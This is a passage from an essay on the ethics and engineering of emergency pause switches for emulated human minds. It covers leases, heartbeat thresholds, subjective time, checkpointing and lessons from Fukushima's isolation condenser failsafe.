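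They argue that the deleted copies were distinct persons, and that destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there are extenuating circumstances, such as when it is the only available means of self-defence. OpenMind had no such excuse, so they conclude that it probably wronged every copy it deleted.

The claim that the copies were distinct persons is the easiest to dispute, and Bradley and Saad don't apply it to everything OpenMind did. They allow that a person may survive having memories erased, or even being split in two. Their charge concerns only the copies that the company deleted completely.

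OpenMind might still plead self-defence, since an emulation with bad goals could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that many copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and that the later ones posed no immediate threat. They compare deleting the later copies to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could be misused. If Emma is more dangerous than an ordinary person, that is because OpenMind created her despite knowing the risk.

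The defence they find most promising is that the copies' lives were so bad that deletion was less bad for them than living on. But OpenMind can't use this defence to show that it did nothing wrong, because using it means admitting the other harms.

Operators who deleted a stranded emulation would offer much the same defence, with more justification, because they didn't set out to make anyone suffer. Even if they were to blame for the emergency through poor maintenance, they could still be right to end it. But the defence works only if nothing less drastic would end the suffering, and a working pause would end it just as quickly. The argument from wrongful destruction is therefore strongest against a switch that deletes people when it could have paused them.

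### Emulations that nobody can cure

Some emulations might be in distress even with a perfect body link. Sandberg expects that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that if it is wrong to pull the plug on a human in some condition, it is wrong to do it to an emulation in the same condition. The result could be "a large number of emulation 'patients'" who use a lot of resources and have no realistic chance of a cure. He expressed the general worry at a conference in New York, saying "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses", according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

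His reasoning depends on a condition that often isn't met in hospitals. Doctors in many countries may withdraw life support from a patient who has no prospect of recovery, especially if the patient would have wanted it. If we treated emulations as equals, we could do the same for them, but we would also have to be as cautious about judging their lives from outside, since many locked-in patients report being happier than their relatives assume.

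Emulations can be stored, an option hospitals don't have with their patients. At the same conference, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg said that emulations might have rights and yet have "existences not worth experiencing", and asked whether to pull the plug or store them indefinitely. For someone in constant agony, storage seems clearly better than continuing to run or being deleted, because it ends the pain, uses much less computing power and leaves open the possibility of a cure. Storing someone who is impaired but content would take away a life worth living, and the saved computing power wouldn't justify that.

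One AI company already stores old systems partly as a precaution of this kind. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its Claude models, which repeats the commitment for models it has deployed or used significantly internally, except in extreme cases such as a legal requirement. Anthropic also says there that it will try to preserve the weights beyond the company's lifetime.

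Nobody knows whether these models have any experiences to protect, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they do. Stored weights also don't include the state of any conversation the model was having, so keeping them is more like keeping an emulation's original scan than its latest checkpoint. Still, the commitment shows that a company can decide to avoid irreversible deletion before anyone knows whether deletion does harm.

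### Which mistake is worse?

Operators may not know whether an alarm is real, so they could stop someone who was well or leave someone to suffer.

Suppose that being stranded for an hour is *k* times as bad as losing an hour to a needless pause, and that the chance that the alarm is real is *p*. Pausing is the better bet if

*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 20, operators should pause whenever the chance is above 1/21, or about 5%. The value of 20 is invented, but anyone who thinks that being stranded is much worse than missing an hour will get a low threshold.

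Deletion is different because it costs the person their whole future even if the alarm is real. Suppose that they have 40 good years ahead, which is about 14,600 days, and that one stranded day is bad enough to cancel out 100 good ones. Then they would be better off stranded than deleted, provided that rescue came within

14,600 / 100 = 146 days

These figures are in subjective time. For an emulation running at 100 times biological speed, 146 days pass in about 35 hours of clock time. On these numbers, deletion is the better choice only if nobody can pause the program and rescue is far off or will never come.

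Some philosophers would reject the calculation because they think no number of good days can make up for extreme suffering. They would have even more reason to pause on weak evidence. They might also prefer deletion to a stranded week, but a pause that works would spare the person both.

### Is a pause nearly always the better mistake?

Switching off an emulated mind seems to be a pause, so long as the mind is off only briefly and someone is committed to restarting it. The case for calling it a pause weakens the longer the mind stays off.

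A paused person loses time with everyone who isn't paused. Missing an hour with a biological family hardly matters, but missing ten years might mean returning to grown children and a spouse who has remarried. If the person's friends are emulations running at 100 times biological speed, even an hour of clock time is more than four days of their lives. Sandberg asks whether emulations have a right to run in real time so that they can take part in the society around them. A switch that repeatedly paused people by mistake could make taking part impossible, even if no single pause did much harm.

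The person will also remember what happened before the pause. The longer the switch took to work, the worse that memory may be, and it could stay with them for life. Restoring a checkpoint from before the accident would avoid the memory, but it wouldn't undo the suffering. If branches are separate people, it wouldn't help the one who suffered. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that giving a stranger a generous gift doesn't compensate you for a theft. The memory may also be the only first-hand account of what a disconnected mind goes through. It seems better to resume the person with a working body, in a calm place, and ask them whether they want to keep the memory.

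The most serious objection to pausing emulated people is that nobody may ever resume them. Operators who would have worked all night to end a stranded person's suffering may feel much less urgency once that person is a paused file, which costs little to store and can't complain. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. That seems right here, because a paused person depends entirely on somebody else having the duty, money and authority to bring them back.

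A stored mind can also be stolen. McKenzie and colleagues mention the fear of running on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about your interests, and a thief who copied a paused person could run them in any conditions. Deletion removes that risk permanently. Some people might reasonably prefer deletion to a century in storage, but they would have to say so before the accident.

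## When should the switch fire, and what should it do?

A needless pause harms an emulated person far less than being stranded does, so a designer can let the switch act on weak evidence. It is harder to make sure the switch acts at all, because most off-switches need a command, which a broken channel can block. The alternative is a brain model that pauses by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Railways and computer networks already use devices that work this way. Nobody has tried one on an emulation, so the evidence comes from engineering and, on detecting distress, from philosophy.

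### Permission that runs out

On many trains, the driver has to keep holding a dead-man's handle or pressing a pedal. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. A watchdog timer does the same for a computer. It counts down to zero, often on a separate circuit, and the program has to keep resetting it. If the program hangs, the timer reaches zero and restarts the computer.

Both devices can miss a failure. A driver who slumps forward may hold the pedal down, and a program may go on resetting its watchdog from some minor routine after the important part has frozen. An ordinary watchdog would also be dangerous for an emulation because it restarts the host, which wipes the host's working memory. The watchdog would have to pause the emulation instead.

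A lease is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A workstation gets a lease on a file for, say, ten seconds, and during that time it can use its own copy without checking with the server. Anyone who wants to change the file during that time needs the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or dropped off the network, the server waits for the lease to run out, which happens even if the server can't reach the workstation.

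An emulation's host could run the brain model under a one-minute lease, which a supervising program on another machine would renew for as long as the body link worked. If the link, the supervisor or the channel between them failed, the renewals would stop and the brain model would pause within the minute. This would not require a stop command, which a fault could block. Galaxy 15, a satellite that had stopped responding to its owner's commands, recovered in much the same way when its battery ran down, but only after 262 days.

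Leases also help after the failure. A supervisor that has lost contact with a host can't determine whether the person there is still running. Restoring a checkpoint on another machine immediately might create two versions of the same person. If the supervisor waits for the lease to expire first, the original should have paused. In Gray and Cheriton's design, a server that restarts after a crash without a record of the leases it granted likewise waits for the longest term it had been giving out. Their guarantee covers crashes and lost messages, but not a host that violates its lease.

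The host has to stop slightly early, to allow for the time the lease took to arrive and for any disagreement between the clocks. In Gray and Cheriton's formula, the usable term is

*t*<sub>c</sub> = *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − ε

where *t*<sub>s</sub> is the term that the server granted, *m*<sub>prop</sub> is the time the message spent travelling, *m*<sub>proc</sub> is the time each end took to handle it, and ε is the allowance for the clocks. If the result is negative, the lease is useless on arrival.

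For file copies, Gray and Cheriton found that short leases gave most of the benefit. They estimated that a ten-second lease would cut a server's total traffic by 27% compared with checking at every read, to only 4.5% more than with leases that never expired. The same trade-off applies to emulations, though the figures don't. A short lease limits how long a person can be stranded, but a long one lapses by accident less often. An accidental lapse is also worse for an emulation, because a workstation can request another lease, while a person's life stops until somebody restarts it.

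A good test for renewing the lease would attach a fresh random number to the commands leaving the brain model. The body would copy the number from whatever commands it carried out into the sensations it sent back, and the supervisor would renew the lease only if the right number returned. This would detect a break in either direction. It would also detect stale data, which counting messages could miss because software may be resending old ones. In Dennett's story, the test would have revealed that one twin was trapped even while the two brains still agreed, because the body was carrying out the other brain's commands and would have returned that brain's numbers.

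### How many missed heartbeats are enough?

Suppose that the body sends one heartbeat a second and the network loses one in 1,000, each independently of the rest. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If the switch fires after two misses in a row, the number of spurious stops is about

31.5 million × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 30 a year

and if it waits for a third miss, the number is about

31.5 million × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.03 a year

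or one in 30 years. One more second of waiting makes spurious stops a thousand times rarer. Among 1,000 emulated people, that is the difference between some 86 needless pauses a day and about 32 a year.

These figures also show whether an alarm is worth acting on. If the link fails once a decade, two misses in a row come from a real failure only about 0.3% of the time, and three misses about 76% of the time. If the threshold for pausing is a 5% chance of a real failure, as in the earlier example, the switch should wait for the third miss.

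The assumption of independence is much too optimistic. Networks tend to lose messages in bursts, because whatever delayed one message is often still there a second later. Suppose the network still loses one heartbeat in 1,000 overall, but after each loss the next heartbeat has a one-in-ten chance of being lost too. Stopping after three misses then gives about 280 spurious stops a year instead of one in 30 years. To get back to one in 30 years, the switch would have to wait for seven misses. A designer therefore needs records of how losses cluster on the actual network, because the average loss rate isn't enough.

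### Five seconds can last more than an hour

Every timer in the switch has to count subjective time. A five-second delay sounds short, but for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed it lasts

5 seconds × 1,000 = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes

To keep the delay to five subjective seconds, the switch must act within five milliseconds of clock time. A question sent from Houston to Tulsa and back at the speed of light would use up all of that time, so the supervisor has to be close to the brain model.

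Heartbeats would also have to speed up, to one every millisecond. If losses were independent, stopping after three misses would still cause one spurious stop in about 30 subjective years. But 1,000 subjective years pass in every clock year, so the operators would have to deal with a spurious stop roughly every 12 days. Losses a millisecond apart are also even less likely to be independent, because a network interruption of a hundredth of a second, which nobody would notice at ordinary speed, would cause ten misses in a row.

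The host could avoid some of this trouble by counting steps of the brain model instead of seconds. If each step covers one millisecond of the person's time, a lease for 5,000 steps lasts five subjective seconds however fast the model runs. A faulty clock can't lengthen the lease. If the brain model hangs, the count stops too, which does no harm.

### Dead or merely slow

A missing heartbeat doesn't show what has gone wrong. The body may have crashed, its computer may be busy, or the message may be stuck in a queue, and all three look the same from the other end. Asking the body if it is still working doesn't help, because the question or the answer can get stuck too.

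In theory, no amount of waiting can show whether a missing heartbeat is late or will never arrive. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985), a paper about recording the state of many computers at once, assumes that a message takes an "arbitrary but finite" time to arrive. If nothing more is known about the delay, the heartbeat could always arrive just after the switch stops waiting. Delays on real networks are more predictable, so a timeout is a reasonable bet.

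Since firing the switch is a bet, it should do only things that would still be acceptable if the body turned out to be fine. Pausing the person is acceptable, but starting a second copy of them somewhere else isn't, at least until the first copy's lease has expired. The software should also discard late messages before anyone resumes the person, who might otherwise feel an hour of delayed sensations all at once.

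### Asking for a pause without a body

An emulated person who has lost their voice and hands could still ask for a pause if software read the request directly from the brain model. The completely paralysed man who spelled out messages did something similar, though he needed surgery first. The emulated person would practise a signal while their body still worked, perhaps by imagining a particular tune while imagining clenching their left fist.

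Few people would do that by accident. But a detector that checked once a second and was wrong once in a million checks would still fire by mistake about 30 times a year, so the software should require the signal twice. The detector also has to run on the brain model's own machines and pause the model from there, because a request sent over the body link would be no better than a button.

This trigger only works for someone who can concentrate, which even the McGill students struggled to do, so a stranded person's silence doesn't mean they are all right. To protect someone too frightened or confused to ask, the software would have to detect distress by itself.

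### Access, Monitor, Prevent

Bradley and Saad, who argued that deleting emulations could wrong them, have also proposed a way to detect and prevent suffering in digital minds, called Access Monitor Prevent. It involves creating only those advanced digital minds whose experiences we have some way of knowing, monitoring how each one functions, and keeping it out of any state associated with suffering in humans. They think this suits brain emulation better than any other route to digital minds, because an emulation, unlike most artificial neural networks, is organised like a human brain.

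Access is the difficult part, and their argument for it adapts David Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips. The thought experiment involves a series of brains that runs from a person's own brain to a digital system. Each is made by replacing no more than a tenth of the one before, and all of them function in the same way. If the digital system's experiences were very different from the person's, so that it saw a green apple where the person saw a red one, then two neighbours somewhere in the series would have to differ noticeably in their experiences. Surgeons could install both versions of the part that differs and flip between them. The apple would flicker between red and green, but the person would go on insisting that nothing had changed, because the two versions function identically.

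Bradley and Saad find it implausible that a rational person could fail to notice this. They conclude that if the digital system is conscious at all, its experiences are broadly like those of the human at the other end. If so, the signs of suffering in the human are also signs of suffering in the emulation, and a monitor can look for them.

That is a better reason to trust human markers than resemblance alone, but the argument has limits, several of which they acknowledge. It applies only if the digital system is conscious, so it can't show that the system is conscious. It rules out large differences in experience but not small ones. Engineers couldn't check a particular emulation by building the whole series, because that would create the minds whose safety is in doubt. They would have to establish the connection theoretically. Searle's objection still applies, because the series ends in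 a brain made of chips, not a program running in a data centre.

A stranded emulation raises a more practical difficulty. The human at the other end of the series is a healthy adult, and most of what we know about the markers of suffering comes from people with working bodies. An emulation with no input corresponds to a human brain that has lost its nerves. There are few reports of what that is like, so although the argument lets us apply what we know about humans to emulations, we have little to apply here.

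Bradley and Saad's basic version forbids any state with the markers of suffering, though they discuss relaxing this for minds whose lives are worth living overall. Even with a complete list of markers, an off-switch that followed the strict rule would pause emulated people during ordinary suffering, such as grief at a funeral.

Distress is more useful as a second piece of evidence. In the earlier example, two missed heartbeats meant a real failure only 0.3% of the time. If a pattern of distress is 20 times as common in stranded people as in others, seeing it alongside the two misses raises the chance to about 6%, just enough to justify a pause. Nobody can measure that factor of 20 until emulations exist. But a monitor that combined the two signals could act sooner than one that used either alone, and distress wouldn't trigger it while the body link was working.

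Their proposal also rules out removing an emulation's pain centre, because the result would no longer correspond to a normal human and nobody could be confident about what it felt. The same objection applies to an emergency sedative that just turns down the activity of every neuron. A sedative that faithfully copied the effect of a real anaesthetic would at least correspond to a human under that anaesthetic.

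### A stopping sequence

Pausing the brain model as soon as the switch fires would end the danger, but it would also interrupt people's lives every time the network dropped for a few seconds. The switch can try gentler steps first, but it must still pause the model if those steps fail.

1. The brain model switches to a fallback body, a very simple simulated body kept beside it on the same machines.
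2. A recorded voice tells the person what has happened.
3. The host slows the brain model down.
4. If the link doesn't recover, the host pauses the model and saves a checkpoint.
5. An alarm reaches a human and keeps repeating until somebody answers.
6. Nothing is deleted without a human decision.

The failsafe depends mostly on the fallback body, which only needs to lie in a quiet room, breathe, hear and speak. It should send the signals that a resting body sends, not zeros. If its heart and lungs supply the person's heartbeat and breathing all the time, and only signals from the outside world come over the body link, then a person who lost the link would lose contact with the outside world but still feel their heart beating and their chest moving.

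Shared causes of failure, which are dangerous elsewhere in the design, are useful here. If the brain model runs in lockstep with the fallback body, it stops whenever the body stops, so the person either has some kind of body or is paused. Lockstep is practical because simulating a bare room for one person takes little compute. The setup can still fail if the fallback body keeps running but sends nonsense, so the supervisor has to send its random numbers through this body too.

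The voice matters because fear can make the experience much worse. It should briefly and truthfully tell the person that the connection has failed, that this is the backup, that a pause will follow in about a minute unless the connection returns, and that they can ask for the pause now. The system should also send the message straight to the brain model's simulated auditory nerve, in case the fallback body's ears don't work.

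Slowing the emulation gives other people more time to respond to a fault before the person has waited long. At 1,000 times human speed, a link that takes ten seconds to recover leaves the person waiting for nearly three hours. If the host drops to human speed at once, they wait about ten seconds. Many faults would clear by themselves in that time, and the person would go back to their day without being paused.

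The alarm is fifth in the list, but it should sound as soon as the sequence starts, since no other step has to wait for it. It needs its own channel to the outside, for the same reasons the switch does.

An operator could break the ban on automatic deletion by accident, because data centres run many programs that remove old files to save space. A script that deletes anything untouched for 90 days would delete a paused person along with old logs. The checkpoint therefore has to be stored where these programs have no write access.

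A comfortable fallback body may make operators slower to help. If they know that a stranded person is in a pleasant, quiet room, they may take their time, and a room that is pleasant for ten minutes could become unbearable over ten years. The pause in step four keeps the person from experiencing such a long wait, as long as nobody can turn it off to avoid having to restart people.

### Which kind of stop?

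The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories for stopping them. The switchgear maker Eaton explains the categories in terms of a motor, and the last column of the table applies them to an emulation.

| Stop category | What happens to a machine | What would happen to an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and the machine stops however it stops | The mind stops, and everything since the last checkpoint is lost |
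| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and then the power goes off | The brain model halts, the host saves its state, and then the power goes off |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The brain model halts, with its full state still in working memory |

A separate standard, ISO 13850, governs emergency stops. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, lists only categories 0 and 1 as suitable for them. That suits machines, because a motor that still has power can start moving again and crush somebody. For an emulation, the danger comes from the computation, and the power preserves the person's state. The first step of an emulation's emergency stop should therefore be category 2. Halting takes a single step of the brain model, but saving its state could take the 33 minutes worked out earlier. Once the checkpoint is stored, the power can be turned off, which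 makes the whole procedure a category 1 stop.

Other rules in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) carry over better. An emergency stop has to override every other function without getting in the way of, for example, the release of trapped people. For an emulation, this means a pause mustn't lock out the tools engineers need to reach the person. The stop mustn't create new hazards, and it may follow a set sequence to avoid them. It must also be designed so that the operator doesn't have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. An operator would hesitate if the button might delete somebody, but has much less reason to if it can only pause them.

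ISO also requires that resetting the stop doesn't restart the machine. Applied strictly, that rule would keep every paused person waiting for a human, even if the link came back two seconds later. It seems reasonable to let the software resume the person automatically if the link passes the random-number test within the first minute or so, and to require a human decision after that. If the link keeps failing and recovering, the software should stop resuming the person, who would otherwise see the world jump forward every few seconds.

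The standard covers only stops that a person triggers with a single action, and it requires that they supplement other protective measures, not replace them. An emulation needs both a lease that expires when nobody is watching and a button that someone watching can press.

### Saving one moment across many machines

A human-scale emulation would run on many machines, and a checkpoint has to fit their separate states together. Blanton (2021) points out in the lecture slides *Global States* that a saved state, such as a hibernating laptop's, has to be logically instantaneous, as if everything had been recorded at one moment. This is usually manageable on a single computer but hard across a network, because the machines have no perfect common clock and messages are always in transit.

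Suppose a neuron on machine A is about to send a spike to machine B. If A saves its state before the neuron fires and B saves after the spike arrives, the neuron will fire again when the emulation resumes, and B will receive the spike twice. If A saves after the neuron fires and B saves before the spike arrives, the spike is lost unless the message in transit was also recorded. A brain could surely survive one missing spike, but if the machines save a second apart while the emulation keeps running, the mismatch covers a second of activity in 86 billion neurons, and some parts of the brain would resume a second ahead of others.

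Chandy and Lamport found a way to record a consistent state while the system keeps running. They compare it to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. Several photographers take pictures while the birds keep flying, then piece the pictures together. The algorithm uses a special message, called a marker, to signal that the sender has just saved its state.

1. One machine starts by saving its own state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a marker to every machine it has a channel to.
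2. When another machine receives its first marker, it saves its own state at once and sends out markers in the same way. It records the channel that the marker came from as empty.
3. The machine then watches its other incoming channels. Any message that arrives on one of them before that channel's marker was in transit at the time of the checkpoint, so the machine saves the message too.
4. When a marker has arrived on every channel, the machine's part is complete. The checkpoint consists of all the saved states and all the saved messages.

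Each spike then appears in the checkpoint exactly once. It is already in the receiver's state, among the saved messages, or not yet sent.

The recorded state may be one that the system could have passed through but never did. A person restored from such a checkpoint would then start from a state they were never in. That probably shouldn't matter to them, since the only departure from their actual history is in the order of events that hadn't yet affected one another.

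The algorithm assumes that channels deliver every message in the order sent, which a broken body link does not do. If the checkpoint included a crashed body, the machines could wait forever for its marker. The checkpoint should therefore cover only the brain model and the fallback body, whose channels presumably still work.

An emergency allows a simpler method than Chandy and Lamport's, because the brain model is about to halt anyway. If all its machines run in lockstep, the host can stop them at the same step, wait for the last spikes to arrive, and then copy everything without rushing. If each machine instead had its own lease and ran freely, some would stop before others, and for a while the person would be running on part of a brain. Lockstep prevents this because when one machine stops, the others have to wait for it. Chandy and Lamport's method is better suited to routine checkpoints,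 which shouldn't interrupt the person's day.

### When the safe default is the wrong one

A lease stops the emulation when no renewal signal arrives, on the assumption that silence means danger. That is a good default only if stopping is safer than carrying on. A failsafe built for one hazard can also make another worse, as happened at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan on 11 March 2011.

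Reactor 1 had two isolation condensers, which can cool a reactor without pumps and so seem ideal for a power cut. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes that run through a tank of water, condenses, and flows back down. According to the American Nuclear Society (ANS), such a tank holds enough water for about eight hours of cooling.

The designers also had to plan for a broken pipe, which could release radioactive steam. A detector measured the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of a bend in each pipe, which would increase if steam rushed towards a break. If the difference grew too large, the detector cut off an electric current, which made the valves close. The detector was fail-safe, because losing its own power would also stop the current and close the valves.

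*IV. Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's interim report, describes the result when the tsunami flooded the plant's power supplies. The pipes were almost certainly intact, but the detector lost power before some of the valve motors did, so the valves began to close. The plant's owner inspected one of them that October and found it completely shut, although no operator had shut it. The valves inside the reactor's containment had stopped partway, probably because their motors lost power before they finished closing. The Science Council of Japan (SCJ, 2017) likewise estimates that the loss of power closed the valves almost completely and that the condenser didn't work from then on.

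The condenser was probably already off when the power failed, because operators had been opening and closing one valve to control the pressure and had just shut it. But the failsafe also closed valves inside the containment, which nobody could reach or operate from the control room, and this made the condenser much harder to restart. Nobody in the control room suspected that these valves had closed for more than two and a half hours, until some indicator lamps came back on at about 18:18. None of the operators on shift had ever seen the condenser run. Staff in the site's emergency centre went on believing for hours longer that it was working, and worried more about reactor 2.

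An emulation's host could easily have a failsafe like this. Suppose it protects the person against hackers by closing every outside connection when it loses contact with the security monitor. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it also closes the body link. If the monitor merely loses power, the person is cut off from their body, and the engineers look for a fault in a body that still works. The host should pause the brain model before it closes the link, or at least switch to the fallback body.

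A pause can stop partway, like the half-closed valves, because a failsafe that needs power to reach its safe state can run out of power first. A host with ten minutes of battery power would save less than a third of a person's data before shutting down. The incomplete copy harms nobody as long as it is only data, but somebody might later mistake it for a whole person and run it. The host should keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete, and only then mark the new one as usable.

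Pausing is also sometimes the wrong default. An emulated surgeon might be halfway through an operation, using a robot body, when one of her senses fails but her hands still work. Pausing her immediately would protect her but endanger the patient. For such jobs, the sequence could let her keep working for a few minutes if she says she can, or hand the robot over to someone else before pausing her.

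### The double failure again

Suppose an emulation runs at 100 times human speed, and at midnight the machine that runs its body link crashes. An ordinary switch on the same machine, which would have sent a stop command, crashes too. The brain model keeps running on other machines. With no other protection, the person would wait 33 subjective days until an engineer arrives at eight in the morning.

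With the sequence in place, the brain model's own machines detect three missing heartbeats, spaced one subjective second apart, and switch to the fallback body. Three hundredths of a second have passed on the clock. The person has spent three subjective seconds without a body, in numbness and silence, and is now lying in a quiet room listening to a voice deliver a 20-second message. The host then slows to human speed and waits a minute for the link to recover. It doesn't, so the host pauses the brain model just after 00:01, and the checkpoint is in storage by 00:35. In total, the person has experienced 83 seconds of the accident.

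Suppose a bad update has also broken the fallback body, so that it runs but sends only zeros. The voice never reaches the person and the host never slows down. Neither body returns the supervisor's random numbers, so the supervisor stops renewing the lease. If the lease lasts one subjective minute, the brain model halts within about 0.6 seconds of real time. The person has spent a minute with no sensory input and no explanation, which could be terrifying but is much shorter than 33 days.

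The worst case is an update that also breaks the supervisor's test, so that it accepts old numbers as new ones and the lease keeps renewing all night. Unlike a stop command, which fails if a message doesn't get through, a lease fails if messages keep coming when they shouldn't. The person's practised signal might still work, or the distress monitor might notice them, but only if the update didn't break that code too. Otherwise, they still have to wait until eight o'clock. The program that renews the lease should therefore be very small, be written by different programmers, and never be updated on the same day as the body link.

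## How reliable must the switch be, and how could that be shown?

The answer depends on how much harm a failed switch does. In subjective time per year, the expected harm is

rate of double failure × time until someone notices × speed × number of copies

In the earlier example with a shared cause, the body link and the switch failed together about 0.01 times a year. Suppose that nobody notices for 30 days. For one mind at human speed, the expected harm is

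0.01 × 30 days × 1 × 1 = 0.3 subjective days a year

and at 1,000 times human speed it is

0.01 × 30 days × 1,000 × 1 = 300 subjective days a year

All the rates here are invented, because there are no emulations to measure. The method comes from safety engineering, but the reason for multiplying by speed and the number of copies is philosophical. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, and that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation.

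Average losses don't show how unevenly the harm falls. Over 80 subjective years, a person running at human speed can expect 0.8 double failures of 30 days each. A person running 1,000 times faster lives those 80 years in about a month of clock time and has only a 1 in 1,250 chance of a double failure, but a 30-day outage would last 30,000 subjective days, or about 82 years. Both lose 24 subjective days on average. Someone might recover from a month without a body, but it is hard to imagine anyone recovering from 82 years without one.

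That comparison assumes that faults depend on how much real time has passed, as they do when a power supply wears out. But a bug that occurs once in every trillion steps of the brain model would occur 1,000 times as often in the faster mind.

Because the four factors multiply, operators can reduce whichever is easiest. Noticing within an hour instead of 30 days cuts the expected harm 720-fold. A better switch can't reduce it that much while a shared cause remains.

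A cap on speed also helps, mainly by shortening the worst outages. But Sandberg (2018) points out that speeding up a valuable process yields more of it in the same time, so a person held to human speed could miss a great deal of life. A compromise would be to run people fast only while an engineer is on watch. If the host drops to human speed for an eight-hour night, someone stranded as the night begins experiences a wait of eight hours instead of 333 days.

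### Does a faster mind suffer more?

The case for a speed cap depends on counting harm in subjective time. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky state, but "do not argue for", the principle that subjective duration counts where the duration of an experience matters in itself. They distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of time. A stimulant may make an hour seem long while the brain's basic operations run at their usual speed. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, by contrast, does about 17 minutes of thinking in a second.

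The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, doubts that an emulation's pain is any worse because it feels longer. His subject is the conscious feeling of time passing, rather than beliefs about how much time has passed. He examines two theories of what this feeling consists in and finds that neither gives a reason to care about it for its own sake.

One theory is that time seems slow when a person's thoughts run fast compared with events around them, which would explain why people often report that time slowed during a car crash. But a pain doesn't seem worse just because the thoughts alongside it move faster. The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film's, and an event with more frames feels longer. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible. Such a mind might have only one unbroken frame whether its pain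 lasted a second or eight hours, so counting frames would give absurd results.

He allows that frames could matter if each were a brief burst of experience followed by an unconscious gap. Packing the bursts more closely would then fill more of the clock with pain. If a burst lasts *x* and the gap after it lasts *y*, closing the gaps makes the pain at most

1 + *y*/*x*

times worse. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

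Many people find a thought experiment for the opposing view more convincing. Suppose tiny probes record everything in a woman's nervous system throughout her life, and after her death somebody simulates the recordings at several speeds. One simulation finishes within an hour and another takes decades. If each simulated woman has the same experiences and can't tell which simulation she is in, their lives seem equally good.

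Mogensen replies that being unable to tell two experiences apart doesn't make them equally bad. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, for one second in one case and two seconds in the other, and then ceases to exist. Every moment *t* of the shorter pain can be matched with moment 2*t* of the longer one. The mind couldn't tell at any matched moment which pain it was having, but the longer pain is still worse. He also rejects the argument that the simulations must be equal because they perform the same computation. Abstract models of computation leave out time, which he regards as a known weakness when they are applied to minds.

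His opponents can reply without an abstract model. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Welfare and Felt Duration* asks us to imagine two identical brains going through the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other. Another, on Mogensen's *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, observes that slowing a processor's clock mostly lengthens the wait between operations. If a long pause doesn't in itself harm a person, millions of tiny pauses shouldn't either.

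This second reply seems strong for emulations, and Mogensen's own formula can be used to support it. Suppose a host computes one millisecond of a person's life in a microsecond, then idles for 999 microseconds to keep them at human speed. If the person has experiences only while the host is computing, removing the idle time makes each clock second of pain

1 + 999/1 = 1,000

times worse. Nobody knows whether experience follows computation that closely, and the sum doesn't apply when the extra speed comes from faster chips. But it makes clock time look like an odd measure for a mind that a computer can halt between any two steps.

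An operator can't wait for philosophers to agree. In his summary, Mogensen puts the chance that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally at 10–30%. That estimate isn't about computers, though he would give much less weight to fast digital minds for similar reasons. Even at a 10% chance that subjective time counts, the 30-day outage has an expected cost of

0.1 × 30,000 + 0.9 × 30 = 3,027 days

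or more than eight years.

The dispute matters more for choosing between precautions. Slowing a stranded person helps if subjective time counts, but if clock time counts, someone who must wait until morning suffers just as much at either speed. Pausing them or finding them sooner helps on both views.

### Setting a target

Suppose that each body link fails once a decade and that operators are willing to see one person in 100,000 stranded each year. The switch can then fail in at most

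0.00001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001

of the emergencies that need it, or one in 10,000.

The standard IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. A device that rarely has to act is rated by its average probability of failure on demand. The table uses the limits given by itemis, a software company, and its last column applies them to a million emulations whose links each fail once a decade.

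| Level | Failures on demand | People stranded each year |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 10 |

One in 10,000 is the boundary between the two strictest levels. But itemis warns that these figures cover only random hardware failures. Nobody can put a meaningful probability on a mistake in the software or the specification, so the standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop a device at each level. Because an emulation's switch would be mostly software, the figure for its level would leave out much of what could go wrong with it.

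A new edition of the standard is expected in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Voting on one part is due to close on 13 November 2026. IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes.

### Tests, spares and votes

*Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Testing* explains that a safety device is more likely to contain a hidden fault the longer it goes untested. Engineers therefore run regular checks, called proof tests, to find such faults before the device is needed in an emergency.

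If hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a year and the tests are *T* years apart, a fault lasts on average for half the interval before somebody finds it. The average probability of failure on demand is then roughly

λ × *T* ÷ 2

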